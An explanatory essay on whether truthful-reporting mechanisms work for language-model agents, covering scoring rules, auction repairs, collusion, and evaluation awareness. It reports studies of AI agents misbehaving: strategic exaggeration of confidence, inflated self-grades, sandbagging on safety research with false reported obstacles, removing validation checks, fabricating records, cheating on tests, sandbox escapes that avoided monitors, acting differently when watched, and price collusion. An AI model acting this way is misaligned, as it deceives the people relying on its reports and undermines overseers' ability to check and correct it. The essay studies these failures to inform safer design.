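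Over about 4,000 trials, the model overstated its chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks, reporting it as 0.85. It almost never understated its chances, reporting 0.85 on 98.3% of the easy tasks. Overconfidence can't explain the false reports, because the model had the correct odds.

They also can't show that the model would lie unprompted. The prompt called it "STRATEGIC", told it to maximise its payoff, and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth "in either direction". This amounts to permission to lie, but it doesn't tell the model which way to lie, and the one-sided pattern of misreports fits the payoffs. With a barer prompt that left out the user's objective, the model often understated its chances on easy tasks because it assumed that a dishonest agent reports the opposite of the truth. Some misreports therefore come from the model's mistaken idea of how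 to play its assigned role.

The model would have lied more if it had predicted the user's response more accurately. In the cases where a payoff-maximiser would always claim 0.85, the model claimed 0.85 on 71.6% of hard tasks. On average, it estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a high report, but she was certain to accept.

Arghal and colleagues then used real mathematics questions, for which the model had to estimate its own chances of answering correctly. When asked directly, the model stated an average confidence of 0.822 and got 72.6% of answers right, an overconfidence gap of 0.096. The delegation game doubled this gap to 0.192. It also made the model's reports less informative. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139, and answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.90 were right 74.0% of the time instead of 86.8%.

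### Why a scoring rule fails at a cut-off

The user in that game could penalise a false report only by withdrawing her trust. One remedy is to pay agents according to a proper scoring rule. This makes truthful reporting optimal when the score is the agent's only payoff, but an agent competing for work also gains from being chosen.

Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is q and reports q + d. Under the Brier score, this exaggeration lowers its expected score by d². If the platform multiplies the score by a weight η, the cost is ηd². Now suppose that the truthful report falls below the cut-off for selection, the exaggerated report clears it, and selection is worth a fixed benefit b to the agent. The change in its expected payoff is

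b − ηd².

The exaggeration pays whenever b is greater than ηd², or equivalently whenever d is less than √(b/η).

For example, suppose an agent's belief is 0.60, the cut-off is 0.65 and the penalty weight η is 1. The penalty for reporting 0.66 is 0.06² = 0.0036, so the agent gains from exaggerating if selection is worth more than that. If selection is worth 1, the platform would need to raise η to about 278 to deter this report. For an agent that had to exaggerate by only 0.01, η would have to be 10,000. No finite η is enough for every agent, because the penalty falls with the square of the exaggeration while the benefit of being selected stays the same.

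The platform could easily miss the problem, because a report of 0.66 instead of 0.60 barely changes any measure of average accuracy. But the work then goes to an agent that is less likely to succeed than the rival it displaced.

Hiding the cut-off doesn't restore truthfulness. Suppose the agent thinks the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A report of r then wins with probability r, and the agent's expected payoff, apart from a constant, is br − η(r − q)². This is largest at r = q + b/(2η), or at 1 if that sum exceeds 1. With b = 0.2 and η = 1, the agent exaggerates by 0.10.

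### Six agents competing for two places

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this inflation in a web-search task with 200 queries. Six agents competed on each query: two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent proposed a result and stated the probability that it was relevant. The platform used the results of the two agents that stated the highest probabilities.

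Zhou and colleagues froze each agent's result, evidence and first stated confidence before mentioning any payoff, so the agent could then change its claim but not improve its work. They took the first stated confidence as the agent's belief, though they describe it as a proxy.

Each model then reported its confidence again under three conditions. The first was a neutral repeat, the second offered a benefit for being selected, and the third added a Brier score on a matching scale. The models had no calculator. Each condition produced 1,200 reports. The last column covers only agents whose first answer was below the cut-off.

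| Condition | Rise over the neutral repeat | Average distance from first answer | Crossed the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral repeat | – | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Benefit for selection | 0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Benefit plus Brier score | 0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

Simply asking again moved the answers by 0.185 on average, yet oddly none crossed the cut-off. Perhaps they moved mostly downwards, in which case part of the rise of 0.218 only restored the agents' first answers. The crossing rates are easier to interpret. They show that the benefit led nearly every losing agent to claim enough confidence to win.

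Adding the score cut the average rise by two-thirds, but about half of the losing agents still crossed the cut-off. This is fewer than the payoffs would justify. Selection was worth 1 and η was 1, so any agent that had to exaggerate by less than 1 would gain by crossing. The models may have weighed the payoffs badly, or they may have taken the mention of an accuracy score as a request to be accurate. Varying η would help separate these explanations, because a payoff-maximiser unsure of the cut-off would exaggerate more when η was smaller, while a model that reacts only to the mention of accuracy would not.

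### Cancelling the benefit and charging for displacement

Zhou and colleagues tested two fixes. The first, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011, subtracts the benefit of being selected from the agent's payment. If an agent gains 1 by being selected, its payment falls by 1. Its report then affects only its score, so reporting truthfully is again its best choice.

To compute the score, the platform has to find out whether a result was good. To save effort, it can audit a random sample of results, including those it didn't use, and scale up the payments. If it audits 30% of results, it divides each audited score by 0.3, which leaves the expected payment unchanged. But the actual payments vary much more. With 10% audits in the search task, their variance was 15.4 times as high as with full audits, and in more than half of cases the platform audited none of the six agents.

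The second repair keeps everything in the first and adds two payments. A selected agent earns an audited reward if its result is good. It also pays for the loss its presence causes the other agents, measured by their reports, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism.

Suppose the same agent, with a belief of 0.60, competes for a single place against a rival who reports 0.65. The place is worth 1 to the agent, and a successful result in it earns a reward of 1.

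| | Reports 0.60 | Reports 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | 1 |
| Payment that cancels the benefit | 0 | −1 |
| Expected reward for a good result | 0 | 0.60 |
| Charge for displacing the rival | 0 | −0.65 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.7600 | 0.7564 |

With only the benefit and the score, exaggerating raises the agent's payoff from 0.76 to 1.7564. Exaggerating lowers the payoff by 0.0036 under the first repair and by 0.0536 under the second. The extra loss of 0.05 occurs because the agent pays 0.65 for a place worth only 0.60 to it, as an overbidder can in a second-price auction. An agent with a belief of 0.80 would gain 0.15 from the same two payments.

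The score is still needed alongside the reward and the charge. Without it, the agent in the example would earn the same from every report below 0.65. In one case that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the agent believed 0.165 but could report anything from 0.01 to 0.36 without earning less.

Both repairs make truthful reporting optimal for an agent that calculates perfectly. The second is less sensitive to miscalculation, because its penalty near the cut-off is roughly proportional to the size of the exaggeration instead of its square. Zhou and colleagues simulated agents that misjudged their payoffs by random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agents' reports changed who was selected in 18.6% of cases under the first repair and 11.2% under the second. Increasing the weight on the score to put the two repairs' payoffs on a similar scale reduced the first figure only to 17.2%.

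The platform also has to know what selection is worth to the agent. If it cancels 0.95 of a benefit that is really 1, 0.05 remains. In the example, the agent would then gain by exaggerating under the first repair but not under the second. If the agent believed 0.64, however, reporting 0.66 under the second repair would lose it only about 0.01, so it would gain by exaggerating there too. With errors of 5% in the estimated benefit, the second repair still produced the honest selection in 46.5% of simulated cases, compared with about 15% for the first.

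Better calibration would not remove the need for a repair. Zhou and colleagues replayed the search task with a program that always chose the most profitable report for each agent. DeepSeek's original confidence was by far the most accurate, but with the score and no repair, the program exaggerated it more than three times as much as either Qwen model's. This is probably because an agent with realistic doubts has to exaggerate more to overtake overconfident rivals.

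The same program also handled 50 database faults. For each fault, six specialist agents competed to have their diagnosis be one of two investigated further. The diagnosis met the benchmark's standard for the top two in 62.7% of cases with the score alone and 90.7% with the second repair. These replays measure the damage that payoff-maximising agents could do and confirm that the repairs work as designed, but they are not evidence of how language models behave, because a program wrote the reports.

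### Choosing from a table of payoffs

In another version of the search task, language models made the final choice. A calculator showed each model the expected payoff of every permitted report but did not mark the best one.

| Payment rule | Crossed the cut-off | Chose a report with the highest payoff | Same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit plus Brier score | 75.3% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
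| First repair | 2.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Second repair | 0.8% | 86.7% | 85.5% |

The first row is a useful control. Most of the models exaggerated where the table showed they would gain by exaggerating. If they had copied their earlier confidence, which was in the prompt, they would have looked truthful under all three rules. They also crossed more often than the models without a calculator did under the same rule, which suggests that help with the arithmetic makes a flawed mechanism easier to exploit.

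But the two low crossing rates don't show that the model would report truthfully without help. The calculator worked out the payoffs from the agent's frozen belief, and under either repair the largest payoff in its table was listed next to that belief, so the model only had to find the largest number. It didn't have to understand the audits or the charge for displacement, estimate its rivals' reports, or recognise that telling the truth was optimal. Zhou and colleagues did not test either repair on models without the calculator, so their experiment can't show whether a written explanation of the rules would be enough.

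The models chose the best report less often under the second repair than under the first, even though the second has the larger margin for error in simulation. The first may therefore be better for agents that can read a payoff table accurately, and the second for agents that have to estimate their payoffs.

### Correcting bids from past results

A platform can also correct the reports instead of changing the incentives. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that splits a problem into steps and auctions each step to a model. Each model reports its confidence that it can do the step. The system adjusts this number using results on similar tasks with known answers, subtracts a penalty for the model's cost and slowness, and gives the step to the model with the highest total.

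Raw confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The system measures error as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The correction reduced this gap from 0.222 to 0.023 for Grok 4.1 and from 0.182 to 0.100 for the vision model Qwen3-VL. The next table shows how the correction affected the percentage of correct answers or solved problems.

| Test | Best single model | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with corrected confidence |
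|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

On four of the five tests, an auction based on raw confidence did worse than using the better model alone. Picking the highest report tends to favor the model that most overstates its chances, so competition can amplify overconfidence even when models report honestly.

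The gains from correction are less certain than they appear in the table. AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference between 90.0 and 93.3 is one problem. On MMLU-Pro, half of the improvement over the single model came from splitting up the questions, and the score was 70.7 without feedback about which answers were right. Correction hardly helped on SciCode, perhaps because the system had learned it from competitive programming.

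*Agora* calls its procedure an auction, but the models receive no payment and the prompt for confidence mentions no benefit from winning. The experiment therefore tests a way to correct overconfidence rather than deliberate exaggeration. Strategic agents would be harder to correct. If an agent always adds 0.10 to its confidence, a platform can subtract 0.10, as the program in the adviser game did. But suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, meets both equally often, and reports 0.99 every time. Based on its record, the platform can correct every report to 0.50, its average success rate. This removes the agent's average gain from exaggerating, but the platform still can't tell which tasks to give it.

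Arghal and colleagues estimated how much such lost information harms the user. At the misreporting rates they measured, a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent misreported.

### Grades, credit and blame

Agents also report on work they have already finished. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the model's training reward. In the other, the model still graded itself, but an outside measure of quality determined the reward. Both conditions used the same prompts, so a difference in grades can be attributed to the reward.

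On one-sentence summaries, the average self-grade exceeded the outside measure by about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not. Part of the 0.55 gap comes from the outside measure, which compares the wording with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The difference between the two gaps is more informative, though some of it comes from worse summaries rather than higher self-grades. Llama's quality score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. Self-grades were less inflated on tasks with clear answers, such as judging whether a film review was positive.

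Unlike a payoff stated in a prompt, training strengthens whatever earned a high reward, so a model can learn to give itself top marks without reasoning about the benefit. A model may also favour its own work without being rewarded for it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents stored faulty work with inflated grades, which made them more likely to reuse it.

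The evidence that agents claim undue credit is weaker. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired copies of Llama 3.3 70B in a foraging game where both players' choices determined a shared reward or loss. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents claimed 0.031 more credit for successes than blame for failures, compared with 0.081 for people. The players split the rewards equally whatever they said, so the agents gained nothing from this mild bias.

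Apparent blame-shifting can have an innocent cause. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), GPT agents traced faults along a chain of companies. In one set-up, they identified the source 44.3% of the time when it lay in another company and only 13.4% when it lay in their own. But agents at the same positions were about as accurate when the chain was not divided into companies. Their position relative to the fault explained the difference, so there was no sign that they were protecting their own company.

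Agents may have a reason to appear less competent than they are. According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models can underperform when a prompt links high ability to bad consequences, although they do so less in programming tasks. A mechanism that corrects only for exaggerated competence would miss this underperformance.

### Competing for jobs on price and reputation

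A platform can choose among agents without asking them about their skill. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market in which agents bid a price for each job and the platform chose among them by price and public reputation, which depended on past performance. Each agent's real skill was a hidden number that it could raise by spending a round training instead of bidding.

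Unlike a claim of skill, a low price reduces what the agent earns when it wins. Models still differed greatly in how they used low prices. Of the eight models tested, gpt-oss-120b won the largest share of the market, 15.0%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. Llama 4 Maverick won 3.7% and never trained.

Under the standard contract, an agent received its full price even for poor work, and only its reputation suffered. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to the quality of the work, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 across several versions of the market. Agents also tended to train more, but this effect was less consistent.

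Prompting agents to compare their reputation with their real competitiveness raised their average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%. The experiment didn't measure whether their self-assessments became more accurate, and the skill they were assessing was part of the simulation. Still, it shows how self-assessment can help an agent decide which jobs to seek, what to charge and when to train, even if the agent never has to report it. The drawback of not using such reports is that the platform discovers talent more slowly. A newcomer starts with the average reputation for its type of work, so a highly skilled one looks ordinary until it has results to show.

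## From a truthful mechanism to a grant of authority

Suppose a company has six coding agents and wants to let one of them change its customer database. It asks each agent for its chance of success, pays the agents under an incentive-compatible mechanism, and gives access to the one with the highest report. The argument for trusting this procedure has five premises:

- Under the mechanism's rules, truthful reporting is optimal for an agent with the assumed payoff.
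- The agent's goal is that payoff.
- The agent finds the optimal report.
- The agent gains nothing outside the mechanism from a false report.
- The agent behaves in use as it did in tests.

If all five hold, the company learns which agent thinks it is most likely to succeed. But that alone doesn't justify giving the agent the database, because an agent that truthfully reports a 90% chance of finishing the job may do so by harmful means. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI's audits found models that used credentials that weren't theirs to complete tasks, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user.

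Zhou and colleagues' mechanism for confidence reports avoids this problem because each agent completes its work before reporting how good it is. In the database example, the agent does the work after winning access, so the company needs separate evidence about how the agent will use that access, even if every report is truthful.

### What the theorem covers

A valid proof may not apply to the rules a company runs. The proof by Zhou and colleagues assumes that the platform knows exactly what selection is worth to each agent, that audits don't depend on the reports, and that agents care only about their expected payoff in the current round. It doesn't cover benefits that the platform can't observe.

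Designers can also disagree about which outcome to judge a mechanism by. In the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, Novikov (2026) distinguishes judging a mechanism by the equilibrium that is best for the designer from judging it by the worst one. The first approach relies on a "benevolence hypothesis" that an agent with several equally good actions picks the one the designer prefers. The GPT-5.1 sellers that cheated when they gained nothing from it violate this hypothesis. Novikov notes that in incentive problems an arbitrarily small bonus can make the hypothesis unnecessary.

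The choice matters even in a second-price auction. Suppose two bidders have values of 1 and 0.5. If both bid truthfully, the first wins and pays 0.5. But if the first bids 1 and the second bids 0, neither can gain by changing its bid, and the seller receives nothing. In the second bidder's position, an agent that understands dominant strategies would still bid 0.5, but an agent that changes its bid only when it has learned from experience that another is better may keep bidding 0.

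### Auctions between learning agents

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies agents of this second kind. Two people each tell their own software agent what an item is worth to them, and the agents then bid against each other in a long series of auctions for identical items. Each agent minimises *regret*, so in the long run its average profit is at most slightly below what it would have earned by making the best single bid in every auction.

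The paper's main algorithm, multiplicative weights, keeps a weight for every bid up to the stated value and picks bids with probability proportional to their weights. After each auction, it adjusts every weight according to what that bid would have earned.

When the agents' values are 1 and 0.5, the agent with the higher value soon learns to bid above 0.5 every time. All such bids win at the same price, so their weights stay equal and the agent picks evenly among them. The other agent now loses whatever it bids and earns zero, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Because those bids set the price, the winner in the simulation paid about 0.27 on average, compared with the 0.5 it would pay against a truthful rival.

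This gives people a reason to lie to their own agents. Suppose a person with a value of 0.4 faces a rival with a value of 0.5. Her agent always loses if she tells it the truth, but if she claims a value of 1, it always wins after a short initial phase. It then pays about 0.27 and earns her about 0.13 per auction.

First-price auctions remove that reason. The winning agent pays its own bid, so it keeps lowering its bid towards its rival's. If the rival bids too low, the winner lowers its bid too, and the rival can then profit by bidding more. This keeps the losing bids near 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the price approaches the second-highest value for a broad class of algorithms that seldom repeat bids that have done poorly, provided the bidding settles down. The people are therefore effectively in a second-price auction, so it is optimal to tell their agents the truth.

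Kolumbus and Nisan prove the second-price result only for two bidders with fixed values whose agents use multiplicative weights, though simulations show similar behaviour with another standard learning algorithm. They expect the seller to lose less when there are many bidders whose values vary. Earlier research found that learning agents reach truthful bids if they all start with a long period of random bidding, because the weaker agent then wins often enough to learn that bidding 0.5 earns more than bidding less.

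A language model that works out the dominant strategy from the rules is not a learning agent in this sense. If it always bids the value in its prompt, its user can do no better than state her real value. But a model that adjusts its bids after seeing past profits, or one that a developer trains on auction profits, could get stuck in the same way, because all losing bids earn the same profit. GPT-4o bid with feedback for 15 rounds, which is too few to tell whether it would get stuck, while the simulation behind the bid distributions ran for five million auctions.

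### The person behind the agent

In all these cases the mechanism receives a report from an agent that acts for someone else. Hoshino and colleagues treat language-model agents as such delegates, and note that delegation makes sense only if the agent's choices are consistent with the preferences of the person it represents. The auction theorem concerns the value the agent uses, which may differ from the person's value.

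A person may misstate her value to her agent to correct for how it bids. GPT-4o bid about 88% of its value in second-price auctions, so a user who valued an item at 30 could tell it 34.09 to make it bid 30, her true value. If she switched to GPT-5 and kept the old instruction, the new agent would bid 34.09 and sometimes pay more than the item was worth to her.

The agent may also misunderstand what the person wants. A model that ranks schools for a family might put too much weight on exam results and too little on the journey to school. Deferred acceptance would give the model no reason to change that ranking, since it matches what the model believes the family wants.

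### Whether the agent pursues the modelled payoff

The best evidence that an agent pursues the modelled payoff comes from experiments that change the incentives and test whether the agent's reports change accordingly. Several reasoning models stop overstating their valuations when lying becomes unprofitable, and GPT-5-mini bids below its valuation in a first-price auction but not in a second-price one.

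An agent that follows payoffs in an abstract game can still respond to other things in real work, such as the stated purpose of a task. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's account of a coding evaluation with matched tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when the prompt presented a task as AI capabilities research, but about 10% when the task was presented as safety research. Before that evaluation, OpenAI researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that did not exist or it had caused itself.

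Marcus Williams, also quoted in the post, sees no evidence that the model did this strategically. He thinks it may find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly. A mechanism could handle an agent that dislikes certain work if the agent reported a lower chance of success on it. False reports of obstacles are harder to handle because they hide the reason for the failure from whoever assigns the work. The model's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misalignment.

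A defender of the argument could point out that companies also hire people without knowing all their motives, but employers usually have other ways to discipline staff, such as dismissal. Evidence about an agent's goal should come from the kind of work it will do, with the subject matter varied and the payoff held constant.

### Reports that are nearly optimal

No agent calculates perfectly, so a useful guarantee has to tolerate small errors. Zhou and colleagues prove such a bound for their full mechanism, which combines a Brier score of weight η with a charge for displacing others. A report r by an agent with belief q costs it at least η(r − q)² compared with the truth. If the agent comes within δ of the highest possible payoff, then

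|r − q| ≤ √(δ/η).

With η = 1, an agent whose payoff is within 0.01 of the best possible can misstate its belief by up to 0.10. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, its payoff would have to be within 0.0001 of the best. This guarantee is weak because the possible misreport scales with the square root of the payoff shortfall, so reducing the shortfall a hundredfold reduces the misreport only tenfold. Increasing η tightens the bound but also increases the payments and their variance.

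Newer models come close to the optimum in familiar mechanisms, so this may be the easiest premise to satisfy. However, unfamiliar wording caused Claude Sonnet 5 to bid far below its values. The bound wouldn't help in that case, because the agent was solving the wrong problem.

### Bidders and sellers who act together

Strategy-proofness means that no agent can gain by misreporting on its own, but two agents with the same owner, or two that can trade favours, may still gain from a joint misreport.

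In the second-price auction with values of 30, 28 and 15, the first bidder saves money if the second agrees to stay out. The second gains nothing by breaking the agreement, because the first still bids 30 and the second would have to pay 30 for an item it values at 28. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would profit from the agreement only by bidding low, perhaps just above 15, and the second could then win the item with a bid of 16. The agreement is therefore safer for the winner under the second-price rule, which is also the rule that makes truthful bidding safe.

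The full mechanism for confidence reports has a similar weakness. Suppose three agents compete for one place, with beliefs of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40, and one provider owns the first two. With honest reports, the first agent wins and pays 0.75 for displacing the second. If the second reports 0.40 instead, the charge falls by 0.35 and the second agent's expected Brier score falls by 0.35², or about 0.12, so the provider gains about 0.23. The right agent still wins, but the platform collects less and receives a false report about the runner-up.

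Language models can coordinate without any such agreement. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model sellers kept prices high even when one model was larger than the other. The larger one sometimes set a high price that the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing models did not reliably disrupt collusion, and that pairs of the same model did not collude more strongly than mixed pairs. The assumption that agents act alone therefore needs testing, though these experiments don't show that the same models would collude in a second-price auction, because ordinary price competition is not incentive compatible.

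The evidence is mixed on whether prompt instructions reduce collusion. Telling agents to avoid collusion reduced it in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, but *Who Leads and Who Collects* describes an earlier study in which enforcement reduced collusion and a ban in the prompt did not. Even if such instructions work, they are a poor remedy when the firm that writes the prompt profits from collusion.

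### Copies that make the same choices

Copies of one model can also act alike without planning to collude. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) studies bidding agents that share a model and never communicate, yet earn the seller less than independent bidders would. The paper argues that current detection methods miss this because they rely on price levels.

For example, two agents in a first-price auction might each bid 10 half the time and 20 half the time. If they choose independently, at least one bids 20 in three auctions out of four, and the seller receives 17.50 on average. If they always make the same choice, the average falls to 15. Each agent's bids average 15 in both cases, so an auditor who looks at one bidder at a time sees no difference. In a second-price auction, identical choices raise the seller's revenue instead. The seller receives the lower bid, which averages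 12.50 with independent choices and 15 with identical ones.

Shared errors matter more when a decision depends on the reports. Suppose three agents check whether a database change is safe, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they are copies that always make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. The company may then count one opinion three times, even if all three agents report honestly. A scoring rule doesn't solve this, because it rewards each agent for its own accuracy and not for the new information it adds.

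Using different models should help when their errors differ, but a designer has to measure whether they do. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* cites earlier work in which a 22% increase in prices fell to between 7% and 10% when the agents were different. The paper also found signs that more random output makes copies act less alike, but with only five settings the trend was not statistically significant.

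### From tests to use

A company that tests its agents in trial auctions assumes that they will behave the same way in real ones. That assumption is harder to defend if the models often suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2026 that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the announcement, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

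A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. By Anthropic's measure, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% of Opus 5.5's. cheema objects that this measure shows neither the direction nor the size of the change.

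In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how well six models respected warnings as coding agents in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Infobae reports that runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when it guessed that it should resist malicious instructions hidden in the task, presumably because it took the genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen also changed the prompt. Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation had no significant effect, while naming the right or the wrong objective moved their success rates substantially in opposite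 directions. The match between test and real situations was approximate, but the prompt experiment doesn't depend on it.

A newer model may change its behaviour in response to a weaker cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. Because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, the result doesn't contradict the finding that merely announcing an evaluation has little effect.

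A model can easily guess the purpose of an auction experiment. In a second-price auction, it will bid its value whether it thinks the test is about honesty or economics. The designer could separate the two in a first-price auction by telling some agents that the experiment measures honesty, others that it measures profit, and a third group nothing. Against rivals who play the equilibrium, an agent with a value of 30 might bid 30 to be honest or 20 to maximize profit. If the stated purpose changes the bids, the designer can't assume that agents would bid the same way when no purpose is stated.

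A model can also mistake reality for a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says it suspects a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic and AISI reportedly disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

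This suggests that a profitable lie to a mechanism in a trial is stronger evidence than a truthful report made when the agent had reason to think someone was checking. The lie shows that the agent can and sometimes will misreport, though not how often it would do so in actual use.

### Does capability help or hurt?

One view is that economic theory fits language models better as they improve. Newer models bid their values almost exactly, their forecasts and decisions fit a single probability more closely, and their lying responds to penalties. If mechanisms fail with people mainly because people make mistakes, they should work more reliably with agents that make fewer. Hoshino and colleagues also found that matching procedures generally produced more stable and efficient results than letting agents negotiate freely, even though the agents didn't always rank their options truthfully.

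The opposing view is that an agent that can find the best truthful report can also find the best false one. Models lied under the Boston procedure mostly when lying could help them. Agents competing for places under a flawed scoring rule also exaggerated more often when they had a payoff calculator. Better calculation helped the designer only after the designer fixed the rule.

These views are compatible as claims about ability, but they differ over what capable agents will choose to do. Capability alone predicts little about that choice. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests of five models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five cheated without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have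 missed some attempts. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and attributes the behaviour largely to training methods.

The second view therefore goes too far if it means that every capable model will exploit every gap. But it is the safer assumption for a designer who doesn't control how the agents are trained or instructed. A small flaw that weak agents overlook may do no harm for years and then do serious harm after a model update.

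### What a designer can do

The available safeguards repair different parts of the argument.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the exact model and wording | Unexpected goals, misread rules | Different behaviour in use |
| A simpler interface | Miscalculation | Outside gains, joint action |
| Conventional software that submits the report | Miscalculation | False information given to the software |
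| Random audits | False claims that someone can check | Concealed conduct, variable payments |
| Track records | Repeated exaggeration | One lie on a very large job |
| A cap on what a report can win | The damage from any failure | Lost value when the agent is good |

Testing has to use the actual model because models differ so much. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, models gamed their scores in anywhere from 0.8% of runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), tests can overstate or understate how much models misbehave in use, but they still help to rank models. Tests are therefore more useful for choosing between two agents than for predicting how often a single agent will lie.

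Ascending clocks and clearer explanations reduce miscalculation, and conventional software can remove it. A program that receives a value of 30 and submits a bid of 30 will never bid below that value by mistake, but somebody still has to supply the value. If the user and the model both want only the user's profit, neither gains by giving such a program a false value in a single second-price auction. If the program learns from results instead, the example of the person with a value of 0.4 applies. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe their software for choosing reports as an implementation tool, not part of the guarantee.

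Random audits work best where a result is plainly right or wrong. They are less reliable for checking how an agent used its authority, because the agent may conceal what it did. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, according to 凤凰网. Attempts that required the most complex actions rarely went undetected.

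A track record deters lying only while future business is worth more than the lie. If an agent earns 1 per honest job and expects 20 more jobs, it has at most 20 to lose, so its record gives little assurance about a job on which a false report would earn 50. The record may also come from an earlier model, because a provider can replace the model behind a familiar name. The difference between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 shows how much a model can change between minor versions.

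Capping what a report can win limits the damage when a premise fails, even if the designer can't predict which one will. It also weakens the incentive to lie. Suppose a platform uses a Brier score with a weight of 1 and tries to cancel the benefit of selection, but underestimates that benefit by 5%. If selection is worth 1, a benefit of 0.05 remains, and the agent can profitably exaggerate by up to √0.05, or about 0.22, to cross a cut-off. If selection is worth 0.1, the limit is about 0.07. If it is worth 25, the remaining benefit is 1.25, and even an agent that is certain to fail would gain by claiming to be certain of success. The platform could raise the weight on the score in proportion to the value of selection, but its payments would grow too.

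In the database example, the company could let the winning agent propose changes to a copy of the data, check a sample of them, and apply only changes that it can reverse. This takes time, and a good agent will sometimes wait for approval it didn't need. The cap should also apply to each provider as a whole, since a provider with ten copies of one agent could otherwise collect ten small grants with the same false report.
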